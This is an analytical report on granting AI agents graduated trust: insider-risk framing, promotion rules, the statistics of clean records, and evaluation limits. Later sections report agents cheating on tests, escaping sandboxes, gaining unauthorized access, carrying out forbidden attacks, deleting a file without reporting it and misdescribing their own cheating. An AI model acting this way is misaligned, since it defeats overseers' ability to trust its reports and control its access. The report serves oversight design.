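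The researchers conclude that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and that the important thing is whether someone is in a position to intervene. Anthropic's later experiment supports the first claim, since paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It doesn't support the second, because neither study planted a dangerous command in a session where the user was only watching. Users who only watch might catch more dangerous commands than users who approve each action, because they aren't clicking through prompts, or they might catch fewer, because nothing requires them to look.

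Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It describes no controls, and auto mode was optional when it published the figure. Developers with plenty of routine, well-tested work had the most reason to turn it on, and they might have shipped more anyway. If the figure compares the same people before and after they switched, improvements in the models could explain some of the difference. Pull requests also vary in size, so 25% more of them may not mean 25% more work. A company could test the effect by turning auto mode on for a random half of its teams, then comparing how many changes each half merged and how many it later had to reverse.

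### A game in which checking costs money

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied how models themselves handle the cost of checking. In Chen's survival game, four players must escape by giving a password with four parts. Each player knows one part, which is the answer to its own arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts, it can see which players have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. Every player starts with four coins, and in each round it has three options:

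- It can pass.
- It can pay one coin to see another player's puzzle and solve it independently.
- It can volunteer a password.

If a player gives the correct password, everyone still alive goes free and keeps their unspent coins. A player who gives a wrong password dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates a player at random. Copies of the model under test play A, B and C. D follows a script so that Chen can decide when D is wrong.

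Some models check a lot whoever their partners are. To separate this habit from trust, Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. Chen counts the drop in checking below this baseline as trust. The table gives the average number of checks per game:

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in first game only |
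|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut it by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. For some models, the drop mostly reflected trust in the rest of the team, though Chen describes it as trust in a proven partner. Without memory, GPT-5.1 directed only about 7% of its checks at D, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3%, so nearly all the checks they dropped must have been on the other teammates, which were copies of themselves.

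The models checked more again after D failed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus went from 1.33 checks per game to 2.51, and Sonnet from 2.20 to 2.87. Models checked a partner with a clean record less within a few games, but after a failure, most models' checking had not fully fallen back by the end of the eleven-game run. Sonnet was an exception, since a single failure in the first game left its total number of checks unchanged. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures were several games apart. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D, while the two Claude models spread theirs over the whole team.

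Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the most, did worst. In the games where D sometimes failed, its players survived 44% of the time, and 99% of their deaths came from rounds where nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1 checked the least, survived 84% of the time and had the best score in every scenario. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy.

The game partly builds in this result, because someone dies whenever the team delays. It also limits the loss from a mistake, since a player with four coins who trusts a wrong answer loses at most those four. Leaving delay aside, a one-coin check is worth buying only if the answer has more than a one-in-four chance of being wrong. In general, if a check uses *c* coins or minutes and reliably prevents a loss of *L* in the same unit, it is worth making when the probability of error exceeds *c*/*L*. If a developer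 needs one minute to check a command and a mistake would destroy 10,000 minutes of work, the threshold is one in 10,000, so the developer should nearly always check.

Chen also acknowledges that the condition with a reliable D had only five runs per model, that the puzzles were simple arithmetic, and that D fails on a fixed schedule, whereas an attacker would behave well until betrayal was worthwhile. The study still shows that checking can use more resources than it saves, and that developers can measure a model's readiness to rely on others before they deploy it. Whether a company should check its agents less depends on its own costs and error rates.

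### The junior employee and the powerful insider

Managers are used to giving work to capable people who make mistakes, and some advisers suggest treating AI agents the same way. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI*, a March 2026 guide for heads of security, tells them to imagine an AI system as "a very new, very junior person". Such a person works best with clear, specific goals, and the manager should decide when they must stop and check in and what evidence they should give that they are on track. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, similarly recommends defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation.

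This is sensible advice about delegating work, but Microsoft doesn't extend the comparison with a junior colleague to decisions about access. It warns that AI confuses data with instructions "much more than humans" do, and gives the example of job applicants who hide praise for themselves in white text on a white page for a model to read. It therefore says that ordinary software must make every decision about access.

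In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* describes an insider as someone who has been given access to valuable things and betrays that trust. Nadella's concern is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and he doesn't assume that models are malicious. Companies already know how to manage people with this kind of access, by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges and logging what they do.

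Nadella wants the same controls around models, placed outside the model so that it can't tamper with them, as Anderson required for a reference monitor. Nadella adds that no model should check its own work or be the only thing an important outcome depends on, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) argues that a bank can employ a superb analyst and still not let her move its money, because ability doesn't determine what someone may do on the firm's behalf.

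Nadella's article supports the case for collaboration, even though it ends by praising systems that let people trust the model least. It treats the model as an insider, meaning that the company has already decided the model needs real access to do its job and is now deciding how to manage the risk. This position combines the access that advocates of collaboration want with the controls that their opponents want. Most of the serious disagreement is then about how much access to give.

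Calling the software an employee can make managers less likely to catch errors. In a study described in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the business professor Emma Wiles and her colleagues gave managers identical documents with errors in them. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the document, others that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, and others that a human employee named Alex had. For most, the label made little difference. But about 23% worked in organizations that already listed AI agents on their organization charts, and in this group the "AI employee" label reduced error detection by about 16%. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* adds that the label shifted accountability away from people and did not increase adoption.

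The effect appeared in only one subgroup, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. A remark by the researchers, quoted in an editor's note introducing a repost of O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), may explain it. They wrote that AI employees seem to count as producers to whom managers have delegated work, but are "not monitored like human subordinates". If so, these managers gave the agent an employee's independence without an employee's supervision.

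### Where the comparison with employees fails

An employee who sends a client's contract to a stranger may lose her job and face a lawsuit. A model has no salary or reputation to lose, and nobody can sue it. Defenders of the analogy can reply that most employees behave decently without thinking about lawsuits, and that training can give a model similar habits. The company that deploys the model also remains liable, so it has a reason to supervise. It can also test a model in ways that no employee would tolerate, such as putting the same temptation to a thousand copies, or erasing a model's memory and starting again, as Chen did. But fear of punishment still won't hold a model back if training has left a bad habit that the tests didn't find.

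Copies of one model create a different problem, because they can all fail together. Imagine a hundred employees who each have a 1% chance of falling for a certain fraudulent email. If they decide independently, probably none, one or two of them will fall for it. A hundred copies of one model with the same instructions may all react alike, so usually none is fooled but occasionally all are. The average number of failures is the same, but a company can survive one leaked contract much more easily than a hundred. A second copy is little help as a reviewer if it misses the same things as the first, which is why Nadella asks for different models. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* adds that AI systems need an insider's broad access but, like outside attackers, outnumber the people who guard against them. Copying also helps defenders, because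 once the developer corrects a fault, every copy can have the correction the same day, whereas a hundred employees would need training one by one.

Employees also change slowly, and their colleagues usually notice, whereas a software supplier can replace a model overnight and keep its name. Microsoft says it monitors the models it hosts for updates that could affect their trustworthiness, and Chen limits every finding to the dated version tested. If the supplier allows it, a company can largely solve this problem by staying on one version and repeating its tests before switching to another.

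Models can be misled by instructions planted in the text they read, and this is the hardest difference between them and human collaborators to explain away. People fall for fraudulent emails too, and the best current models ignore nearly all planted instructions that attackers haven't tailored to them. But an employee who has been fooled once is likely to be warier next time. A model doesn't learn from the experience unless its developer retrains it or the surrounding software stores a warning, so an attack that works may keep working. Attackers can also rehearse privately against a copy of the model as often as they like, which they can't do with a human employee.

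The analogy is therefore useful for deciding what to ask of an agent and when it should report back, but it is a poor guide to how an agent will behave when someone tries to manipulate it.

### Trust and reliance

Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance helps to settle how much the phrase "trusted collaborator" claims. Kant's neighbors set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied only on his habits. On Baier's account, trusting someone means relying on their good will, so people whose trust fails can feel "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers often forget the second half of this phrase and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal.

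To call a model a trusted collaborator in Baier's sense is to claim that it means well, which is a much stronger claim than that it usually does good work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust* describes other accounts, including one on which people trust someone whenever they judge the risk of relying on them to be low, so a dependable coding agent already qualifies. The philosopher Katherine Hawley took a middle position, on which trusting someone means relying on them to meet a commitment, whatever their motive. It isn't clear whether a model can have commitments, though the company that sells it can.

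According to the encyclopedia, it is also true that beyond some point, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less they trust them. By this standard, auto mode is not trust, since a classifier checks every shell command. Advocates of collaboration recommend reliance rather than trust, with some discretion for the model and a good deal of monitoring. Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. A company should not widen a model's permissions in that hope, because wider permissions alone will not retrain the model.

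Software design can do without most of what the stronger sense of trust involves. An engineer deciding whether a coding agent may merge its own changes needs to know how often it makes mistakes, how bad they are and whether anyone can undo them. Whether the agent cares about the company or could betray it is irrelevant to that decision. It would also be unwise to base permissions on that question, since philosophers don't agree on how to go about answering it.

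Motives matter in practice because they affect what happens in situations nobody has tested. Baier notes that after a poisoning scare, shoppers may rely on security guards to frighten off poisoners. That works only while the guards are there. Similarly, a model repairing code might leave the tests alone because its training taught it to fix the underlying fault, or because it learned that graders notice deleted tests. Models with these different motives would look the same in a hundred supervised repairs, but they could behave quite differently when nobody was checking.

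## How can an AI system earn a higher trust level?

Graduated trust depends on evidence from supervised work. For example, a hundred supervised repairs limit how often a coding agent plausibly makes mistakes in repairs of that kind, though they reveal little about its motives. A company that adopts graduated trust has to decide exactly what it is trusting, what each level permits, what evidence justifies a higher level, and who approves the change.

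### What holds the trust

A company should at least tie its trust to one fixed version of a model, because a supplier can replace the model and keep its name. Tying trust to a deployment, meaning one version together with its instructions, tools and data, is better because the same version can behave very differently with other instructions and tools.

Most recent designs grant trust more narrowly, for one kind of work at a time. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, lets an agent act alone on one category of fault but requires a person to approve its actions on another. *Soei* (2026) gives coding agents a separate trust level for each class of task. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) keep a separate record for each pair of a resource and a type of action. An agent might then be free to write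 documentation in one repository but never be allowed to read a password file.

Judging trust separately for each kind of task or resource keeps the evidence relevant, but the evidence builds up slowly. If an agent does 600 tasks a month, spread evenly across 30 kinds, the company has 600 results for judging the agent as a whole but only 20 for judging it on each kind. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that pooling results across resources would reduce the number of approvals needed, but they keep the records separate.

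The evidence also has to match the new permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines an increase in permissions as any change that allows a consequential request the old permissions would have refused, so both a higher spending limit and a new tool count. Under its rules, evidence that an agent analyses well does not show that it can act alone. For example, a coding agent that has written five hundred accurate comments on bug reports has not shown that it can fix a bug. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) adds that each higher level should require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark, though engineers have to choose both numbers.

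### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give one of the more explicit promotion rules. Their agent learns a particular professional's way of working, and it holds a separate level for each skill:

1. **Observe.** The agent takes in records of the professional's work and produces nothing. After a set number of sessions, a person may move it up without any test results.
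2. **Sandbox.** The agent drafts outputs for one skill. A person reviews every draft, and none has any outside effect.
3. **Draft.** The agent prepares outputs for real use, and a person approves each one before it takes effect.
4. **Autonomous.** The agent acts alone while software monitors its work, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

The two later promotions depend on the correction rate. The software groups the agent's outputs for a skill into windows of *N* consecutive outputs and counts how many a person corrected:

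ρ(*W*) = corrected outputs in window *W* / *N*

If a person corrected 6 outputs in a window of 50, the rate is 12%. A skill qualifies for promotion if it meets these conditions:

- **C1:** the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **C2:** the correction rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
- **Q1:** if the company has a validated automatic scorer, a required share of the window's outputs reach a minimum score.

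Even then, the skill stays where it is until a person records an authorization. Demotion needs no such approval.

An agent that needs no corrections from the start would never qualify under C1, because its correction rate cannot fall. An ordinary agent can meet C1 by luck, since a drop from three corrections to two in a window of 50 counts as an improvement. The test therefore relies mostly on C2, and C2's strictness depends on the window size and the ceiling, which Weber and Taneja do not specify. They also warn that the rate can fall because the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

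The pilot was small, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. One model wrote the answers and another scored them on six qualities. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the system had material on the professional's methods. This is some evidence that the material helps, but the pilot did not test the promotion rule.

### The Agentic Company OS

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, also attach trust to skills. They propose that a company keep its working knowledge in text files that people and agents both read. The file that describes a skill also states its trust level. On the same sales call, one agent could judge by itself whether a customer is a serious prospect but only draft its side of a contract negotiation. The two designs divide the levels differently:

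| Digital Apprentice | Agentic Company OS |
|---|---|
| Observe: no output | Shadow: drafts actions, never carries them out |
| Sandbox: a person reviews every draft | Assist: a person approves each action |
| Draft: a person approves each output before use | Autonomous-sampled: acts alone, and a person checks a sample |
| Autonomous: acts alone under monitoring | Full: acts alone, with a later audit |

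The sampled level fills a large gap in the Digital Apprentice, where a skill goes straight from needing approval for every output to needing none.

Agents also write to these shared files, so an agent could raise its own trust level. Larsen and Moghaddam prevent this with a rule that rejects any change to a trust level made by a language model. Only a person may raise a level, although a simple program may lower one. When an agent requests an outside action, ordinary code reads the skill's level from a verified copy of the file and allows or refuses the action, so an attacker gains nothing by convincing the agent that it has full trust. Some actions, such as legal commitments and large refunds, always need a person's approval.

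Larsen and Moghaddam's position paper includes no experiment and leaves open how results should move a skill to a higher trust level. Their design complements the Digital Apprentice, which has a rule for weighing results but gives less detail on protecting the recorded level. Neither design settles how many good results are enough.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails at a task with some fixed probability *p*, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because an agent with any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time:

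(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact requirements: 299 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

The bound is the highest rate that remains plausible, and the agent's actual rate may be much lower. But the bound is high when the record is short. An agent with no corrections in 50 outputs could still have a correction rate of nearly 6%. Taneja and Weber describe requiring ten clean approvals as a common rule, and calculate that it leaves a failure rate of 25.9% possible. They admit that their own product still uses ten by default.

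One failure weakens the bound considerably:

| Failures | 95% bound after 300 runs | Runs needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |

Less demanding standards also require more trials when some fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports that showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

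Taneja and Weber's ledger discards the record and restarts the count after a failure. To meet a 2% bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence, an agent needs 149 clean runs in a row. They calculate that an agent with a 2% failure rate would need 965 approvals on average to reach that streak. By the same formula, an agent with a 0.2% failure rate would need about 174. The rule favours better agents, but restarting the count after every failure will eventually promote the 2% agent too. The 95% confidence applies only when the number of runs is fixed in advance.

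Small risks add up over many actions, just as they do over repeated attacks. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 actions carry a 99.3% chance of at least one failure. A company that can tolerate only one failure a year therefore has to use that limit to work out what failure rate it can accept per action.

### Starting from a prior belief

The rule of three ignores what the company knew before the trials. Bayesian statistics includes it as a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand. For a failure rate, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *n* runs with *k* failures, it becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). Here is what 300 clean runs do to three different priors:

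| Prior | Average before | Average after | 95% bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): every rate equally likely | 50% | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Beta(1, 999): confident the agent is good | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Beta(10, 90): earlier tests went badly | 10% | 2.5% | 3.9% |

Starting with no particular expectation gives a bound close to the rule of three's. The confident company's bound was already 0.30% before the trials, so it learned very little from the 300 runs. The pessimistic company would need nearly 1,500 clean runs to bring its bound down to 1%. Both companies updated correctly on the same results, so a disagreement about whether to promote the system may come from their different priors.

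A company needs grounds for an optimistic prior, and a supplier's good history is an obvious candidate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a similar case, in which a method of developing software had succeeded *n* times out of *n*. Someone who began with no knowledge of the method's success rate should put the chance that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By the same formula, if a supplier's last eight models all met the company's standard, the chance that the ninth will is only 9 in 10, and even this assumes that the ninth resembles the others.

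### Repeated trials carry less information

The 0.4% limit on Trajectory Labs' result against auto mode is calculated as if all 720 failed attacks were independent, but they came from 72 scenarios run ten times each. An attack that fails once will probably fail again in the same scenario, so ten runs of one scenario provide less information than one run of each of ten scenarios.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones and 1 if they always agree. (It has nothing to do with Weber and Taneja's correction rate, which uses the same letter.) For *m* runs per scenario, a standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ:

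| ρ | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.744 | 94 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The value 0.744 comes from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), in which Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Repetition may add even less on other tasks. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model carried as much information as one or two independent ratings.

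Attacks on agents may be less correlated than programming problems, but the evaluation can't show whether they are, because no attack succeeded, leaving no variation to measure. Kaur also cautions that the correction is approximate and recommends a model that gives each scenario its own success rate. With ρ at 0.744, that model lowers the bound from 3.2% to about 2.3%. The true bound is probably between 0.4% and 4%, and the testers could have lowered it much more by writing new scenarios than by repeating the old ones.

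*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds the same difficulty in other developers' reports. For example, one OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at a single task, so the number of attempts can't be entered directly into the formula.

### Very low failure rates

Some failures are so harmful that even 1 in 10,000 is far too many. For aircraft software, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

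Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain rarely cause failures.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and nobody had any prior view of its reliability, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving another thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. Anyone who concludes from a thousand-hour test that the program will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed that before testing.

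AI agents can be easier to test than flight software. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing could reach the aircraft standard in about 16 days. An agent that handles a few software updates a day is closer to this than to a flight computer, and a company can run many copies at once. By 2011, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that the doubt is then about the simulation and the check that decides whether each answer is right. If the check wrongly passes some failures, 30,000 clean simulated runs no longer support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

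It is more practical to avoid needing such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which leads to separate, redundant safety mechanisms. Taneja and Weber apply the same idea to agents. Their system sorts actions into 33 classes, and 13 of them always require approval, however clean the agent's record. These include reading credentials and deleting a repository, which is no easier to undo when the agent has a long record.

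### Evaluation, track record and limited trial

A company can collect evidence before it deploys an agent, while people supervise its work, or during a trial in which the agent acts alone within tight limits. Pre-deployment evaluation is the fastest option, is easy to repeat for a new model version, and can include situations that are rare or dangerous in real life. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a good precaution. Its method uses one set of cases to choose the rule for when an agent may act without review, then freezes the rule and tests it on 375 other cases, so nobody can adjust the rule to fit the test.

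Evaluations can easily leave out an important test, though. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) examines agents that analyse satellite images after disasters. Nine of the twelve benchmarks it reviews never test whether an agent declines to answer when no suitable image exists. The paper concludes that current evidence supports using these agents only as assistants.

A track record comes from the company's real work, so each kind of case appears as often as it does in practice. *Trust Before Autonomy* would require agents to work on real cases in shadow mode, alongside human analysts, before they prepare finished products for approval. But a track record builds slowly and may never include hostile cases. People are also still checking the system's work during this period, so the record can't fully show what will happen once they stop. Taneja and Weber say they cannot close this gap from the record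 alone.

A limited trial addresses this gap because the agent acts without prior approval. Its limits, such as a cap on the number or value of actions, keep any mistake small. They also keep the number of results small, so a short trial can reveal an obvious problem but can't establish a low failure rate. The three kinds of evidence work best together.

### A promotion decision from start to finish

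Suppose the photo editor uses a few hundred open-source packages, whose maintainers regularly publish new versions. For each new version, an agent reads the release notes, runs the editor's tests, and either recommends merging the update or refers it to a developer. It recommends about 60 merges a month, and a developer reviews each one. The company is considering whether to let the agent merge these updates itself.

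The team starts by limiting the permission to one model version with its current instructions and tools, and to minor updates to packages the editor already uses. The agent may merge into the development branch, but a person still approves every public release. This fits Taneja and Weber's scheme, in which merges into a protected branch never become automatic.

Next, the team decides what failure rate it can accept. It counts a recommendation as a failure if a reviewer rightly rejects it, or if someone has to reverse or repair the merge within 30 days. A review takes about five minutes, and a bad merge takes about four hours to fix. Reviewing saves time only if the chance of a failure exceeds 5/240, or about 2%, so the team sets its tolerance at 2%.

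A malicious package, however, could steal the keys for publishing the editor. To bound the rate of malicious merges at 1 in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 clean merges, which would take about 42 years, so it relies on controls instead. The machine that tests updates holds no publishing keys, and ordinary code makes the agent wait a week before merging any new version, which gives other users time to notice an attack.

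The team then fixes the size of the test. Each of these plans supports a 2% bound with 95% confidence, but they treat good agents differently:

| Failures allowed | Recommendations needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |

Requiring a perfect record would reject a good agent more than half the time, so the team decides to allow at most one failure in 236 recommendations. The trial will take about four months.

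Before the count begins, the team replays 400 old updates, including 40 known to have broken something. The agent recommends merging 5 of those 40. Since about 3% of the editor's updates break something, this suggests a failure rate of roughly 0.4% in normal work. The replay is useful because an agent that approved every update would fail only 3% of the time in normal work, so it could look careful in a short trial. The team also plants hostile instructions in the notes for 50 updates. The agent follows none of them, but after only 50 tests the true rate could still be nearly 6%, so the team keeps the controls against malicious packages.

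Over the next four months, the software records each of the agent's 236 recommendations before the developer reviews the update. One turns out badly. The tests pass and the developer approves the merge, but the new version handles colour differently and exported photos come out too dark. The agent has used its one permitted failure, and the upper bound on its failure rate is just under 2%.

The team then runs a one-month trial in which the agent merges up to three updates a day and a developer examines each merge afterwards. The agent makes 55 merges without a failure. On their own, these would not rule out a failure rate of about 5%, but they give the team its first evidence of what happens when nobody reads an update before it is merged, such as whether two updates that work separately fail together.

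The head of engineering reviews the results and signs the promotion. The signed record, which the agent cannot edit, lists the model version, the packages and branch the promotion covers, and the daily limit. At the observed rate of bad merges, the company can expect about three a year. It would lose 12 hours to them and save 60 hours of reviews. If the true rate is close to 2%, the company will roughly break even.

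The agent still can't merge major new versions. These tend to change more, and the agent has no record with them. If the supplier replaces the model, the team can repeat the replay within days, but the 236 recommendations will have come from a model the team no longer uses.

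## Can a good record mislead, and how can a trust level be verified?

The photo editor's update agent was promoted after one failure in 236 recommendations. The upper bound on its failure rate, just under 2%, applies to later merges only if they resemble the recorded ones. The updates must be of the same kind, the model and its setup must stay the same, and no attacker can have studied the agent in the meantime. The developers must also have noticed the bad updates, and the agent must work the same way when nobody is checking. The log can look clean even when one of these conditions doesn't hold.

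### New tasks, new teammates and new versions

A long record usually consists of tasks the agent was able to complete. Suppose the server that runs the photo editor's tests breaks down one night. The agent can report that it couldn't test the updates, or it can make them look tested. Its 236 recommendations provide almost no evidence about which it will do, because the server was working when it made each of them.

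Several serious incidents have involved tasks with no proper solution. Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Its testers had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert.

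An agent's record from working alone may be a poor guide to how it will behave in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could read each other's submissions. When there were no earlier submissions to read, 33% of agents cheated to pass the visible tests, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem with nothing to copy, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

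New model versions usually behave better than earlier ones, but not always. In one of Anthropic's simulated coding tests, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to get out of its sandbox in 35% of runs. The rate rose to 59% for Claude Mythos 5, then fell to 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A company that gave GPT-6 Astra its predecessor's trust level would have been relying on evidence about a different model.

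Ordinary use also includes few deliberate attempts to break the agent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of test results from an AI security company, covers a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people attacked a range of models. Only 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts worked, but about one participant in four succeeded at least once. The same models would have had a much cleaner record if none of their users had been attackers.

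Finally, the log can understate failures because tired or lenient reviewers miss them or let them pass. If reviewers record a share *d* of the failures, the recorded failure rate is *d* times the true rate. If they recorded only half, a bound of 2% calculated from the log would mean a true bound of 4%.

### Passing without doing the work

When a program rather than a person judges success, the agent may learn to satisfy the program. This form of specification gaming is called *reward hacking*. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of runs but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of the recorded successes were false. The strictest warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%. An earlier audit of different models found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs.

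Asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't reliably reveal cheating. Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat at least sometimes, and the models described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some may have misunderstood the rules. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, which suggests that training matters more than ability.

Cybersecurity exercises may bring out unusually bad behaviour, since the agent's task is to break into something. Gray Swan measures cheating on more ordinary tasks. In an example given by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. These are some of the results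 from December 2026:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking near the top is uncertain because there are so few scenarios. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. But uncertainty of that size can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%, so a buyer can learn a good deal from the table. The table doesn't rank general trustworthiness, though. Google's newest models cheated more than the leaders but were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection.

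### Models that work for the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer hopes the model learns to do what people want, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want.

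Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it:

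| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The copies differed only in the documents they were trained on, so the beliefs they learned from those documents must have caused the difference in conduct. The gap grew from 16 points to 78 over the training run. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training rather than instructions because a capable model might recognize an instruction about graders as a test. They saw a similar trend in trivial coding-style choices, although its strength varied between tasks.

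The 87% is not an estimate for any product on sale, because o3 is an old model and these versions had no safety training. Still, if late o3 had been the photo editor's update agent, it might well have given careful recommendations to developers who rewarded them.

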